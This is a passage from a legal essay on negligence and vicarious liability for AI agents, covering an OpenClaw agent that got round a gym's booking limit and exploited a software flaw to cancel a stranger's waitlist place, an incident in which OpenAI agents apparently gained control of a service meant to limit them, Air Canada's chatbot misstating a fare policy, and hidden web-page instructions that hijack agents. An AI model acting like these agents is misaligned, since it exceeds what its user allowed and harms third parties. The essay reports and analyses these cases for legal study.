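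California has chosen claims that avoid most of the difficulties a prosecutor would face. It does not have to show that anyone intended access to Hugging Face, and it can argue from what a careful company would have expected given its teams' combined knowledge. OpenAI's reply that other laboratories have had the same problem is weak against that argument, because a danger that every laboratory has reported is easier to foresee. OpenAI would have a better reply if it could show that other laboratories, with the same warnings, would also have restarted the tests on 7 July. Legislators have introduced bills in response to the incident, and under some of them future courts would not have to decide what a careful laboratory would have done.

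## The gym booking: harm the operator did not foresee

OpenAI's staff had weeks of warnings from their own monitoring tools. A private person who runs an AI agent has no monitoring team, and may truthfully say afterwards that he never thought of the danger. In August 2026, an Australian who wanted a place in a gym class had to give a similar explanation.

### What the agent did

The man, known publicly as Andrew, used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act for a person through their accounts. He found booking his morning workouts a chore and gave the job to the agent, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, which draws on an ABC News report. The agent bypassed the gym's limit on how far ahead customers could book and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waitlist.

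The gym's booking software did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation held it. The agent found this flaw and told Andrew that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test cancelled that stranger's place and moved Andrew from fourth to third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. He later had it write to the software company about the flaw.

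Accounts of the second request differ. According to Information Age, Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up, but according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked it to do so. A human assistant would normally answer the question before acting, although people also phrase orders as questions.

Some readers doubted the whole story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, but the legal questions are the same even if he embellished it. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the case "pretty fun" and said that the latest models from the leading labs usually refuse to behave like this.

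If his account is true, he is unlikely to be criminally liable. The main Australian offence of tampering with computer data applies only if the person knows the change is unauthorised, and he learned of the cancellation only after it had happened. A civil claim is more plausible. Nemko Digital's *Autonomous AI Agent Hacks Gym Website in Australia* (2026) lists the user, the agent's developer, the maker of the underlying model and the operator of the booking system as possible defendants, and describes the question as untested in Australian law.

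### Duty, and what the stranger lost

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage which was not too remote.

The duty is easy to establish when careless conduct injures someone physically. It is harder when the claimant has lost only money, because one careless act can cost thousands of people a little each. Australian courts allow some of these claims. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and neighbouring growers lost their export market although their own crops were healthy. The High Court of Australia held the company liable, partly because the growers belonged to an identifiable group who could not protect themselves.

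The people ahead of Andrew on the waitlist were just as identifiable and helpless. But the stranger lost at most one gym class, negligence law doesn't compensate for annoyance, and the stranger had no contract with Andrew to rely on. The gym would have an easier claim if its terms forbid what the agent did, because Andrew would normally be in breach of contract whether or not he had been careless.

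Suppose Femi makes the same two requests of the same agent, but at a clinic that offers heart scans. The agent deletes the reservation of the woman at the head of the queue. Nobody tells her, so she keeps waiting for a call, and she has a heart attack that doctors would have prevented if she had had the scan. Femi never imagined that anything like this could happen.

Her claim would meet fewer obstacles, because she has suffered a physical injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) uses a similar example, in which a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority and the patient dies. American states would differ widely on the question of duty in that case. Courts in Oregon in effect presume a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume one, but will set it aside for strong policy reasons. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge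 there could dismiss the claim before a jury heard it, on the ground that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error.

### Breach and the Hand formula

Femi breached his duty if he failed to take reasonable care. In the state of Victoria, where the gym is, a statute requires that the defendant knew or ought to have known about the risk, and that the risk was "not insignificant". The court then considers how probable the harm was, how serious it was likely to be, how much trouble it would have been to prevent, and how useful the activity was.

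An American judge, Learned Hand, had put most of this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard he could have called for help in time. Hand wrote *P* for the probability that the barge would break away, *L* for the loss if it did, and *B* for the burden of taking adequate precautions. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

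*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no figures on any of these. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges.

The next table applies the formula to Andrew and Femi, using invented numbers. The precaution is a setting that makes the agent ask before it changes anyone else's booking, and it costs the operator $2 of time per request. Losing a gym class costs the stranger $40. Losing a place in the queue for a scan leads to a $500,000 injury in one case out of 100, so the average loss is $5,000.

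| Request | *P*, chance that the agent removes someone | *L*, average loss | *P* × *L* | *B* | Negligent to skip the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book me a gym class | 1 in 1,000 | $40 | $0.04 | $2 | No |
| Move me up the gym's waitlist | 1 in 10 | $40 | $4 | $2 | Yes |
| Book me a heart scan | 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 | $2 | Yes |
| Move me up the clinic's waitlist | 1 in 10 | $5,000 | $500 | $2 | Yes |

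The chance of harm rises a hundredfold between the two gym requests because the agent has almost no proper way to move someone up a waitlist. It can wait for people to drop out or ask the gym for a favour. Köbis and colleagues' die-roll task was similar in this respect. A reasonable person should be more careful with a request that is hard to satisfy honestly, even if this operator sees nothing unusual in it.

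By then Andrew also seems to have known that the agent had got round the limit on advance bookings. This was a warning like the one OpenAI received on 5 July, though smaller, when it found its agents in control of a service that was supposed to limit them.

The formula gives a clear answer only when its inputs are known, and nobody knows *P* with any confidence for a new kind of agent. Small changes in the numbers can also change the answer. If the operator catches only half of the agent's bad ideas when it asks him, the precaution saves $2 on the gym's waitlist and costs $2, so the formula no longer settles whether he should take it. Some tort scholars object to using the formula at all where people may get hurt. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argues that the law should require people to avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can, instead of stopping when the next precaution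 costs more than it saves. Femi was careless on either view, because he could have protected the woman at the clinic for the price of a bus ticket.

### Causation in fact

The woman must next show that she would have escaped injury if Femi had taken care. A claim can fail on this point even when the defendant was seriously careless. In a 1969 English case, a casualty doctor sent away three night watchmen who were vomiting after drinking tea. One of them died of arsenic poisoning, but his widow lost her claim because doctors could not have treated him in time to save him. If doctors would have found the woman's condition too late to treat it, Femi owes her nothing for the heart attack.

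Femi might also say that the precaution would have made no difference, because he always clicks "approve" without reading. That should not help him, because he is being compared with a careful operator, who would read the request first.

### How broadly to describe the harm

Careless people are not liable for everything that follows from their carelessness. The best-known American case on this limit is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man who was jumping onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales at the far end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railway and lost by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the parcel's appearance suggested danger to someone standing so far away. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that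 everyone owes everyone a duty not to create unreasonable risks, and that the court had to decide how far down the chain of consequences liability should go.

English and Australian courts treat most such cases as questions of remoteness. The leading case began in Sydney Harbour in 1951, when the crew of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The manager stopped the work, took advice, and restarted it, believing that oil floating on water would not burn. Hot metal then fell on cotton waste, which acted as a wick and set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would catch fire. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, and it did. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal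 for Australia, held that this was not enough to make them pay for the fire, because the damage had to be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

Two years later the House of Lords showed how generous that rule can be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. He won because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and it didn't matter that the burns came about in an unforeseeable way.

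The two cases are consistent only because the judges described the harm at different levels of detail. The boy would have lost if the Lords had asked whether "injury by explosion" was foreseeable, and the wharf's owners would have won if the Privy Council had asked the same about "damage to the wharf by oil". Judges can disagree about the level of detail within a single case. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), two teenagers in London jacked up an abandoned boat to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The Court of Appeal thought the accident unforeseeable, but the House of Lords restored the injured teenager's award because the council that left the boat there should have foreseen that children would meddle with it and get hurt somehow.

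The same choice decides the case against Femi, and against Andrew if the stranger had lost something worth suing over.

| What the agent did, described | Could a careful operator have expected it? |
|---|---|
| It deleted the reservation of the person in first place, using a flaw in the booking software | Hardly |
| It got the place by improper means, at another customer's expense | Yes, at least once he had asked it to move him up |
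| It did something it should not have done | Yes, almost always |

Femi's lawyer will use the first description and the woman's lawyer the second. Under the UK taskforce's statement, a deployer is probably liable unless "acts of the kind in question" were unforeseeable, so the lawyers would still have to argue about what kind of act this was.

One good way to choose is to ask why the defendant's conduct was careless. A careful operator would have told the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking because a change might take a place from somebody. The deletion is an example of that danger, so the second description is the right one. The third is too broad, since it would make Femi liable for harm unrelated to the reason for taking care. If the agent had somehow crashed the clinic's telephones while loading the booking page, it would have done something it should not have done, but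 protecting the telephones is not the reason for telling an agent to ask about bookings.

Several writers on AI favour describing the harm fairly broadly. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reports growing doubts about whether traditional rules can cope with systems whose acts are not entirely foreseeable. According to Abungu's summary, Herbosch thinks negligence still works as long as the *category* of harm was foreseeable. Gabriel Weil similarly proposes holding developers liable where the general risk was foreseeable but the specific harm was not. This approach follows *Hughes* closely and needs no new law, but it leaves much to the individual judge. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it isn't clear how courts will decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable.

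### The agent's choice as an intervening act

Femi could also argue that he made a harmless request, and that the agent's choice to delete the reservation was an intervening act that broke the link between him and the injury.

People have been making this argument since at least 1773. In *Scott v Shepherd*, a man threw a lighted firework into a covered market. It landed by a stallholder, who threw it away to save himself and his goods, and a second stallholder did the same. It then exploded in Scott's face, and he lost an eye. The court held the first thrower liable, because the others had acted on instinct to protect themselves.

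According to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), a later choice normally breaks the causal link only if it is the free, deliberate and informed act of another person who means to exploit the situation. The stallholders' acts were not free in this sense. An AI agent's act does not qualify either, because the rule requires a second person who can take over the responsibility, and the law does not treat the agent as a person.

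Even if a court treated the agent as if it were a person, Femi would still have trouble avoiding responsibility. A later act does not break the causal link if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *March v Stramare* (1991), a driver parked his truck in the middle of an Adelaide road at night to load it, and a drunk man speeding home drove into it. The High Court of Australia held the truck driver partly responsible, because the risk of careless drivers is the reason not to park there. Likewise, the risk that the agent would jump the queue was the reason to monitor it.

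According to Abungu, Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that an AI system's *unforeseeable* actions will often break the causal link. That may be true, but the argument depends entirely on the actions being unforeseeable, and it adds nothing to what Femi could already argue under remoteness.

Femi's position would be stronger if another person had interfered. Solum (2026), in *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, presents Adrian McCullagh's article on who is liable when someone hacks, hijacks or otherwise manipulates an AI system. OpenClaw was exposed to such manipulation. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that a web page can contain hidden instructions that an agent then follows, and that OpenClaw stored some credentials unencrypted. A person who planted such instructions to wreck the clinic's waitlist would be acting freely and deliberately. Even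 so, Femi could be liable if his duty included guarding against intruders. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. He had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

How much of the agent's conduct a court should attribute to Femi also depends on facts that tort lawyers already consider when one party acts for another. These include how much control he kept, what he authorised, how far he relied on the agent to choose the method, what he could foresee, and how far the agent strayed from its task. Michael Bratman's account of planning helps to explain why these facts matter. People usually settle on an aim and leave the means until later, and Femi left the means to the agent. It deleted the reservation to do what he had asked, using access he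 had given it. Had it used the clinic's system to mine cryptocurrency, it would have abandoned his plan, and attributing the result to him would need some other justification, such as that he had been clearly warned it might do this.

### What later operators ought to foresee

A court judges the defendant by what people could have known at the time. In 1947 two patients at an English hospital were paralysed after routine operations. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody then knew this could happen. The patients lost in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), and Lord Denning said the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital making the same mistake in 1954 would be negligent, because the danger had by then appeared in a textbook.

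Published incidents with AI agents can have the same effect as that textbook. Earlier in 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. On 11 August, the day after the ABC's report on the gym, ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued a notice about it. The agency warns that agents may find shortcuts that achieve an objective in ways that conflict with the user's intent. It advises individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where those actions may affect other users.

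If Femi made his request in December 2026, a lawyer for the injured woman would confront him with that notice. Whether he had read it would not matter, because news outlets had already reported that an agent removed a stranger from a queue. If he had made the request in January, the lawyer would have had far less evidence. Andrew's job in the industry matters because a court may expect him to know more about agents than an ordinary gym-goer does.

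Official advice is not law, but it can influence the standard of care. A court can still find that an operator who ignored it took reasonable care. In a lecture announced in the University of Melbourne's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants*, Jeannie Paterson, a law professor there, considered how government guidance affects firms' liability for AI harms. Companies will find such guidance especially hard to ignore. The law firm Thomson Geer advises Australian organisations that they may be liable in negligence for reasonably foreseeable harm that better design, testing, supervision or safeguards could have reduced.

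An incident shows that a harm can happen, but not how often, and one reported incident may come from millions of uneventful bookings. A court that has just heard about it may set *P* too high, much as Kamin and Rachlinski's participants did once they knew about the flood. An incident may also give little warning of a different kind of harm. An agent that insults a stranger online gives little reason to expect that another will delete a hospital appointment, unless one describes both as "agents harm third parties while pursuing a task". And if Steinberger is right that newer models usually refuse, an operator in 2027 may reasonably expect less trouble than the reports from 2026 suggest.

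### Unpredictability as the developer's choice

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst gave an early account of the difficulty AI creates for people who rely on its advice, such as doctors. A doctor may foresee that a diagnostic system will be wrong in 3 per cent of cases but be unable to tell which ones, since the system is useful precisely because it finds patterns that doctors cannot see. If using the system is reasonable overall, a patient it misdiagnoses may have no claim against anyone who used it. Selbst also identified other complications, including people's limited ability to supervise a machine, new security flaws, and errors that fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

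An agent's operator is in a somewhat better position to prevent harm than Selbst's doctor. Femi could not have guessed that the agent would find a flaw in the booking software. But he would have recognised "cancel another patient's reservation" as wrong as soon as he saw it, so he only needed to arrange to see such actions before the agent took them.

The developer of an agent may raise the same defence as the doctor. Monash Lens (2024) describes AI systems as having emergent behaviour that their creators often cannot predict, and treats this as a problem for negligence claims. Abungu rejects the defence, drawing on later work by Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Engineers always leave something out of the problem they are solving. Someone who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but does not consider where the beans come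 from. Selbst and his co-writers call these decisions abstraction choices. Abungu argues that the opacity and independence of AI agents result from similar choices, because developers could have used simpler models whose reasoning people can follow but preferred accuracy and scale. On this view, developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they chose.

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that carry out many steps on their own. When deciding whether a duty exists, American judges would treat injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (its pursuit of something other than what people intended) as foreseeable. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. In New York, where a judge might now stop their case, the family of Abungu's heart patient would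 get to a jury but could still lose.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating criticize proposals of this type. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries makes nobody safer, since people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the duty might encourage general precautions such as more transparent models.

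The argument from abstraction choices shows that developers can foresee surprises, because they build systems that find their own methods. It is less successful in showing that they are at fault. Calling a design careless requires pointing to a better one, and a transparent model such as a decision tree can't book a gym class on an unfamiliar website. Limits on what an agent may do to other people's data would be a more realistic alternative. The argument also doesn't transfer easily to operators. Femi made no abstraction choices, but he did choose a tool whose main attraction is that it works out its own method, and it would be odd if that feature excused him from considering what method it might use.

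### Whether people can be to blame for what they did not foresee

None of this settles whether Andrew *did wrong*. Like Dan, he may never have thought of the danger, and the dispute over Dan is about whether people can ever be blameworthy for a risk they didn't notice.

H. L. A. Hart thought that people could be to blame for harm they did not foresee. In a 1961 essay, he imagined a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets a train. The man says afterwards that he just didn't think. Hart saw no reason to accept this as an excuse if the man had normal memory and intelligence and a fair opportunity to use them. On this view, Andrew is to blame if he could have stopped to ask how anyone moves up a waitlist. He had as long as he liked to type the message, and he knew more about AI than most people.

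Michael Zimmerman denied that capacity is enough for blame. In a 1997 article he argued that people who act in ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. They did not choose their ignorance directly, so the blame must come from something they did earlier, such as skipping a safety briefing. But if they didn't realise that skipping it was wrong, they were ignorant then too, and the same question arises. They are therefore to blame only if they earlier did something they believed was wrong at the time. Few careless people have such an act in their past, so Zimmerman accepted that much less behaviour is blameworthy than people suppose.

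Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reached a similar conclusion about criminal law in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), where they argue that only a conscious choice to take an unjustified risk deserves punishment. They describe parents who start a bath for their small child, go to greet their dinner guests, and forget about the bath. The child drowns. The parents never chose to expose the child to a risk they were aware of, and once they had forgotten the bath, no decision they could have made would have reminded them of it.

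George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) takes the other side with a milder example. A mother collects her children from school on a hot day and leaves the dog in the car, expecting to be gone for a minute. A dispute at the school takes all her attention, and hours later she finds the dog unconscious. Most people hold her responsible, though she never decided to endanger it. Sher argues that she is responsible because her forgetting fell below a standard that applied to her and came from her own attitudes and habits of attention, which make her the person she is. On his account, responsibility does not depend on what a person was conscious of at the time.

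Zimmerman's argument is valid, but its premise that wrongdoing must always begin with a belief that one is doing wrong is weak. It would most readily excuse the most self-satisfied people, since it never occurs to them that other people count. Sher avoids this result but blames too many people, because tiredness and bad luck also work through a person's habits of attention. Hart's test, which is whether this person could have noticed the danger, seems the best of the three for operators. Under it, Andrew at his leisure is judged differently from a nurse who types the same request at the end of a double shift.

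### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to see or avoid a pedestrian, but people blame him for getting drunk when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. It suggests blaming Andrew less for his message about the waitlist than for his earlier decision to set up the agent, give it his account and let it act without asking.

In 2005, Manuel Vargas raised a difficulty with tracing. He imagined Jeff, who at fifteen deliberately makes himself more of a jerk to be popular. It works, and as a middle-aged manager he cheerfully humiliates the employees he lays off, unaware that he is doing anything wrong. We naturally blame Jeff and trace the blame to his choice at fifteen. But no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs, so it isn't clear how that choice can make him blameworthy for humiliating the employees.

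John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Vargas had described the outcome too narrowly. They argued that it was enough for the boy to be able to foresee treating *some* people badly at *some* point if he became a jerk, even if he could not foresee the layoffs. This is the reasoning of *Hughes*, and it has the same weakness, because a sufficiently vague description makes any outcome foreseeable. When Andrew installed the agent, he could have foreseen that it might one day do something inconsiderate to somebody. That supports a mild criticism of how he set it up, but not blaming him as if he had removed the stranger himself. It makes more sense to trace the blame to the second request, since the danger was much more specific by then.

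### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody would be responsible for some of the harms caused by learning machines. He wrote that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict its behaviour. Makers and operators have that control over ordinary machines, but they lose it when a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns. The machine cannot be held responsible either. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, and thought that society must either give up such machines or accept that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility will not cover them.

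Even if nobody could predict this act, someone may have had enough control to be responsible for it. Dog owners cannot predict which visitor their dog will bite, but they can keep it on a lead. Andrew could have limited what the agent could do without his approval. In 2021, Daniel Tigard went further and denied that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, arguing that people have several ways of holding one another responsible and can often adapt them to new cases.

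Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, writing in the same year, thought there were four gaps, which call for different remedies. Nobody may be culpable for a harm, nobody may be able to explain it to the people affected, nobody may be able to account for it to the public, and those who build and use a system may not see it as their job to prevent harm. The gym case fits this analysis fairly well. Andrew's culpability is slight, but the agent's messages record exactly what it did and why, so nobody lacks an explanation. The people involved could also have done more to prevent the harm. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist quoted by Information Age, blamed both OpenClaw's lack of strong guardrails and the gym's unprotected booking system.

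Gaps in legal liability are a separate matter, because a legislature can close them without blaming anyone, for instance by making companies pay for harm that was not their fault. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks important gaps remain in the law on AI agents, especially concerning model developers.

The moral gap remains in cases where everyone took reasonable care and someone suffered anyway. Maximilian Kiener proposed in 2022 that people can sometimes fill it by choosing to take responsibility, much as a decent person apologises and helps after an accident that was not their fault. Andrew partly did this when he tried to restore the stranger's place and reported the flaw, though there is no record that he told the stranger.

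## The Air Canada chatbot: whether a company answers for its AI as for an employee

Andrew ran his agent for himself, but companies run agents that deal with customers and patients. When a company's employees do harm through carelessness, the law often makes the company pay, even if its managers did nothing wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada was responsible for a false answer from its chatbot.

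### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply included a link to the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

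Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The argument would have been just as weak if a human clerk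 had given the answer, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should have been 670.88, since two of his sums are out by ten dollars, both in the airline's favour.)

### Attribution and fault

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

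Rivers attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada in a few sentences, without considering whether anyone at the airline knew of the answer or could have predicted it. But attribution alone did not make Air Canada liable. Rivers also found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", which is a finding that the company itself was at fault.

He gave little support for that finding. He asked why customers should trust one page of the website more than another, and why they should have to check one part against another. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt behaved sensibly, but they don't show what a careful airline would have done differently. In practice, an unexplained wrong answer was enough for the finding. That is defensible here because Air Canada had all the evidence about its chatbot and did not even tell the tribunal what kind it was. An airline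 that produced records of thorough testing would be harder to find at fault.

Five days after Rivers issued the decision, Hedley wrote to a legal mailing list (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024), calling it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, but expecting many similar cases to follow. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The step may be smaller than it looks. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been giving answers that an employee had written. Carelessness is easier to find in a wrong answer that an employee wrote than in one that a language model composed.

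### Why employers pay for their employees' wrongs

Suppose Gita owns a ferry company. Hugo, who works at its help desk, tells a passenger without checking the rules that her dog can travel in the cabin. She buys a non-refundable ticket, and the crew turn the dog away. Hugo was negligent, so the company has to pay, even if Gita trained him well and had never known him to make a mistake. This is vicarious liability, where one party is liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, such as employment, even though the first party was not at fault. English courts require employment or a similar relationship, and a close connection between the wrong and the work.

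Judges and scholars have given several reasons for the rule. A customer can rarely recover much from a clerk, while a company usually has insurance and can spread the cost through its prices. The company profits from Hugo's work, so it seems fair for the company to bear the losses that work causes. The rule also encourages the company to take precautions even when no outsider could prove it had neglected them, such as hiring clerks who are more patient.

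In *Bazley v Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada made the risk created by a business central to vicarious liability. A charity ran homes for troubled children, and one of its employees sexually abused them. The charity had checked his background and been told he was suitable. The court still held it liable, because his job included bathing the children and putting them to bed, which greatly increased the risk of abuse. In *Jacobi v Griffiths*, decided the same day, the court held by four votes to three that a children's club was not vicariously liable for an employee who had committed most of his abuse at his own home. His job let him meet the children but gave him much less power over them than the employee in *Bazley* had.

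In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock. On his way aboard he turned some wheels on the dock wall. They opened valves that flooded the dock, and the ship slid off its supports. Although nobody could have predicted that particular act, Judge Friendly held the government liable because it was foreseeable that sailors crossing the dock might damage it somehow. He added that the government would not have been liable if the man had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

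Friendly distinguished this from foreseeability in negligence, where a foreseeable danger matters because it gives someone a reason to take a precaution. In vicarious liability, foreseeability matters because a risk typical of a business is one of the costs of running it, whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm. The risk that a chatbot will occasionally misstate a fare is as typical of an airline's business as the risk that a careless clerk will.

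### The UK statement

Vicarious liability still requires that someone has committed a wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed this requirement in its final statement, published on 7 July 2026. The drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, limited the statement to harm that nobody intended. It is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

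*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the conclusions. Its author, Whittaker, was a member of the expert group that supported the drafters. Because an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using AI, and a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A company that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the other elements of the claim are present.

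The table applies these rules to the passenger with the dog.

| Source of the wrong answer | Who was at fault? | Does Gita's company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo, who did not look up the rules | Hugo | Yes, vicariously |
| Hugo, who copied an AI tool's answer without checking it | Hugo | Yes, vicariously |
| An AI agent that the company put online untested | The company | Yes, for its own negligence |
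| An AI agent that the company tested thoroughly and checked daily | Probably nobody | Probably not in negligence |

The last row shows where AI and employees differ. Gita may have known that an occasional wrong answer was inevitable, but negligence also requires a failure to take reasonable care. The taskforce's remark that deployers are "highly likely" to be liable unless the kind of act was unforeseeable seems broader than this, but foreseeability alone would probably not be enough under the ordinary rules the taskforce was describing.

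The passenger's own behaviour can reduce the compensation. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce says that a user's fault, such as ignoring the warnings supplied with an AI system, can reduce liability but never remove it. An English judge might therefore have considered whether Moffatt should have followed the link. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) advise companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI and may be wrong. Such a warning helps, but it fits poorly with the purpose of a help desk, which is to give customers answers they can rely on.

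Developers are more exposed to liability as their systems need less human input. The taskforce looks at a system's capabilities, its autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received. This makes sense, because when nobody reviews each action, the system's designers may be the only ones who could have prevented the harm. But the taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose models are usually not liable for unforeseeable uses. An agent built on such a model is highly autonomous, which increases the developer's exposure, but also very general, which tends to reduce it.

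### Duties that a company cannot hand over

Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, meaning they remain responsible for the care taken even when they give the work to someone else. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council owed her such a duty. These duties protect people, such as pupils, patients and prisoners, who depend on an organisation's care and have no control over how it provides that care.

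Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. The patient therefore does not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

This does not turn the tool into an employee. Under *Woodland*, the contractor must have been negligent, so a patient may still lose their claim if the tool fails even though everyone took reasonable care. The duties are also rare, and Gita's passenger would not be owed one.

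### Proposals to treat machines as employees

The last row of the table gives Gita a reason to replace Hugo with an agent. If both make the same number of mistakes, her company pays for all of Hugo's negligent mistakes but only for the agent's mistakes that the company should have prevented. Some scholars think the law should be neutral between the two, so that customers do not lose protection when a company automates a job.

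*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* starts from the related worry that harm from unpredictable and unintelligible machines will be impossible to trace to human wrongdoing. Anat Lior argued in 2020 for treating AI systems as agents whose principals are liable for them. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposed that companies be held responsible for algorithms they control and benefit from, much as they are for their workers.

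Any such rule has to define what counts as a wrong by a machine. If every harmful error counts, the rule amounts to strict liability. The alternative is to ask whether the act would have been negligent if a person had done it. Ryan Abbott, later a member of the taskforce's expert group, developed a version of this test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). The test works well for Hugo's job, because a court knows what a competent clerk does, but less well when the machine does something no human could do or makes a mistake no human would make.

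The limits on an employer's liability also need adapting for AI agents. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of spite. An AI agent has no private life, so almost everything it does might count as part of its work. Friendly's test gives a better limit because it depends on whether the harm is typical of the activity.

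The case for extending vicarious liability is strongest for businesses. They profit from the work, can insure against its risks and would otherwise have employed people to do it. None of this applied to Femi when he asked an agent for a heart scan. A statute limited to commercial uses would therefore be easier to justify than one that covered everyone.

### Google's AI summaries

A court does not have to look for an employee if it treats an AI system's words as the company's own. A regional court in Munich did this on 28 May 2026, in a case about the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that two publishing companies won a preliminary injunction. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), a summary had wrongly described a publisher as running subscription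 scams under changing names.

Google argued that users were responsible for checking the results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument and held the company directly liable. Google has announced an appeal and says the summaries reflect information already on the web.

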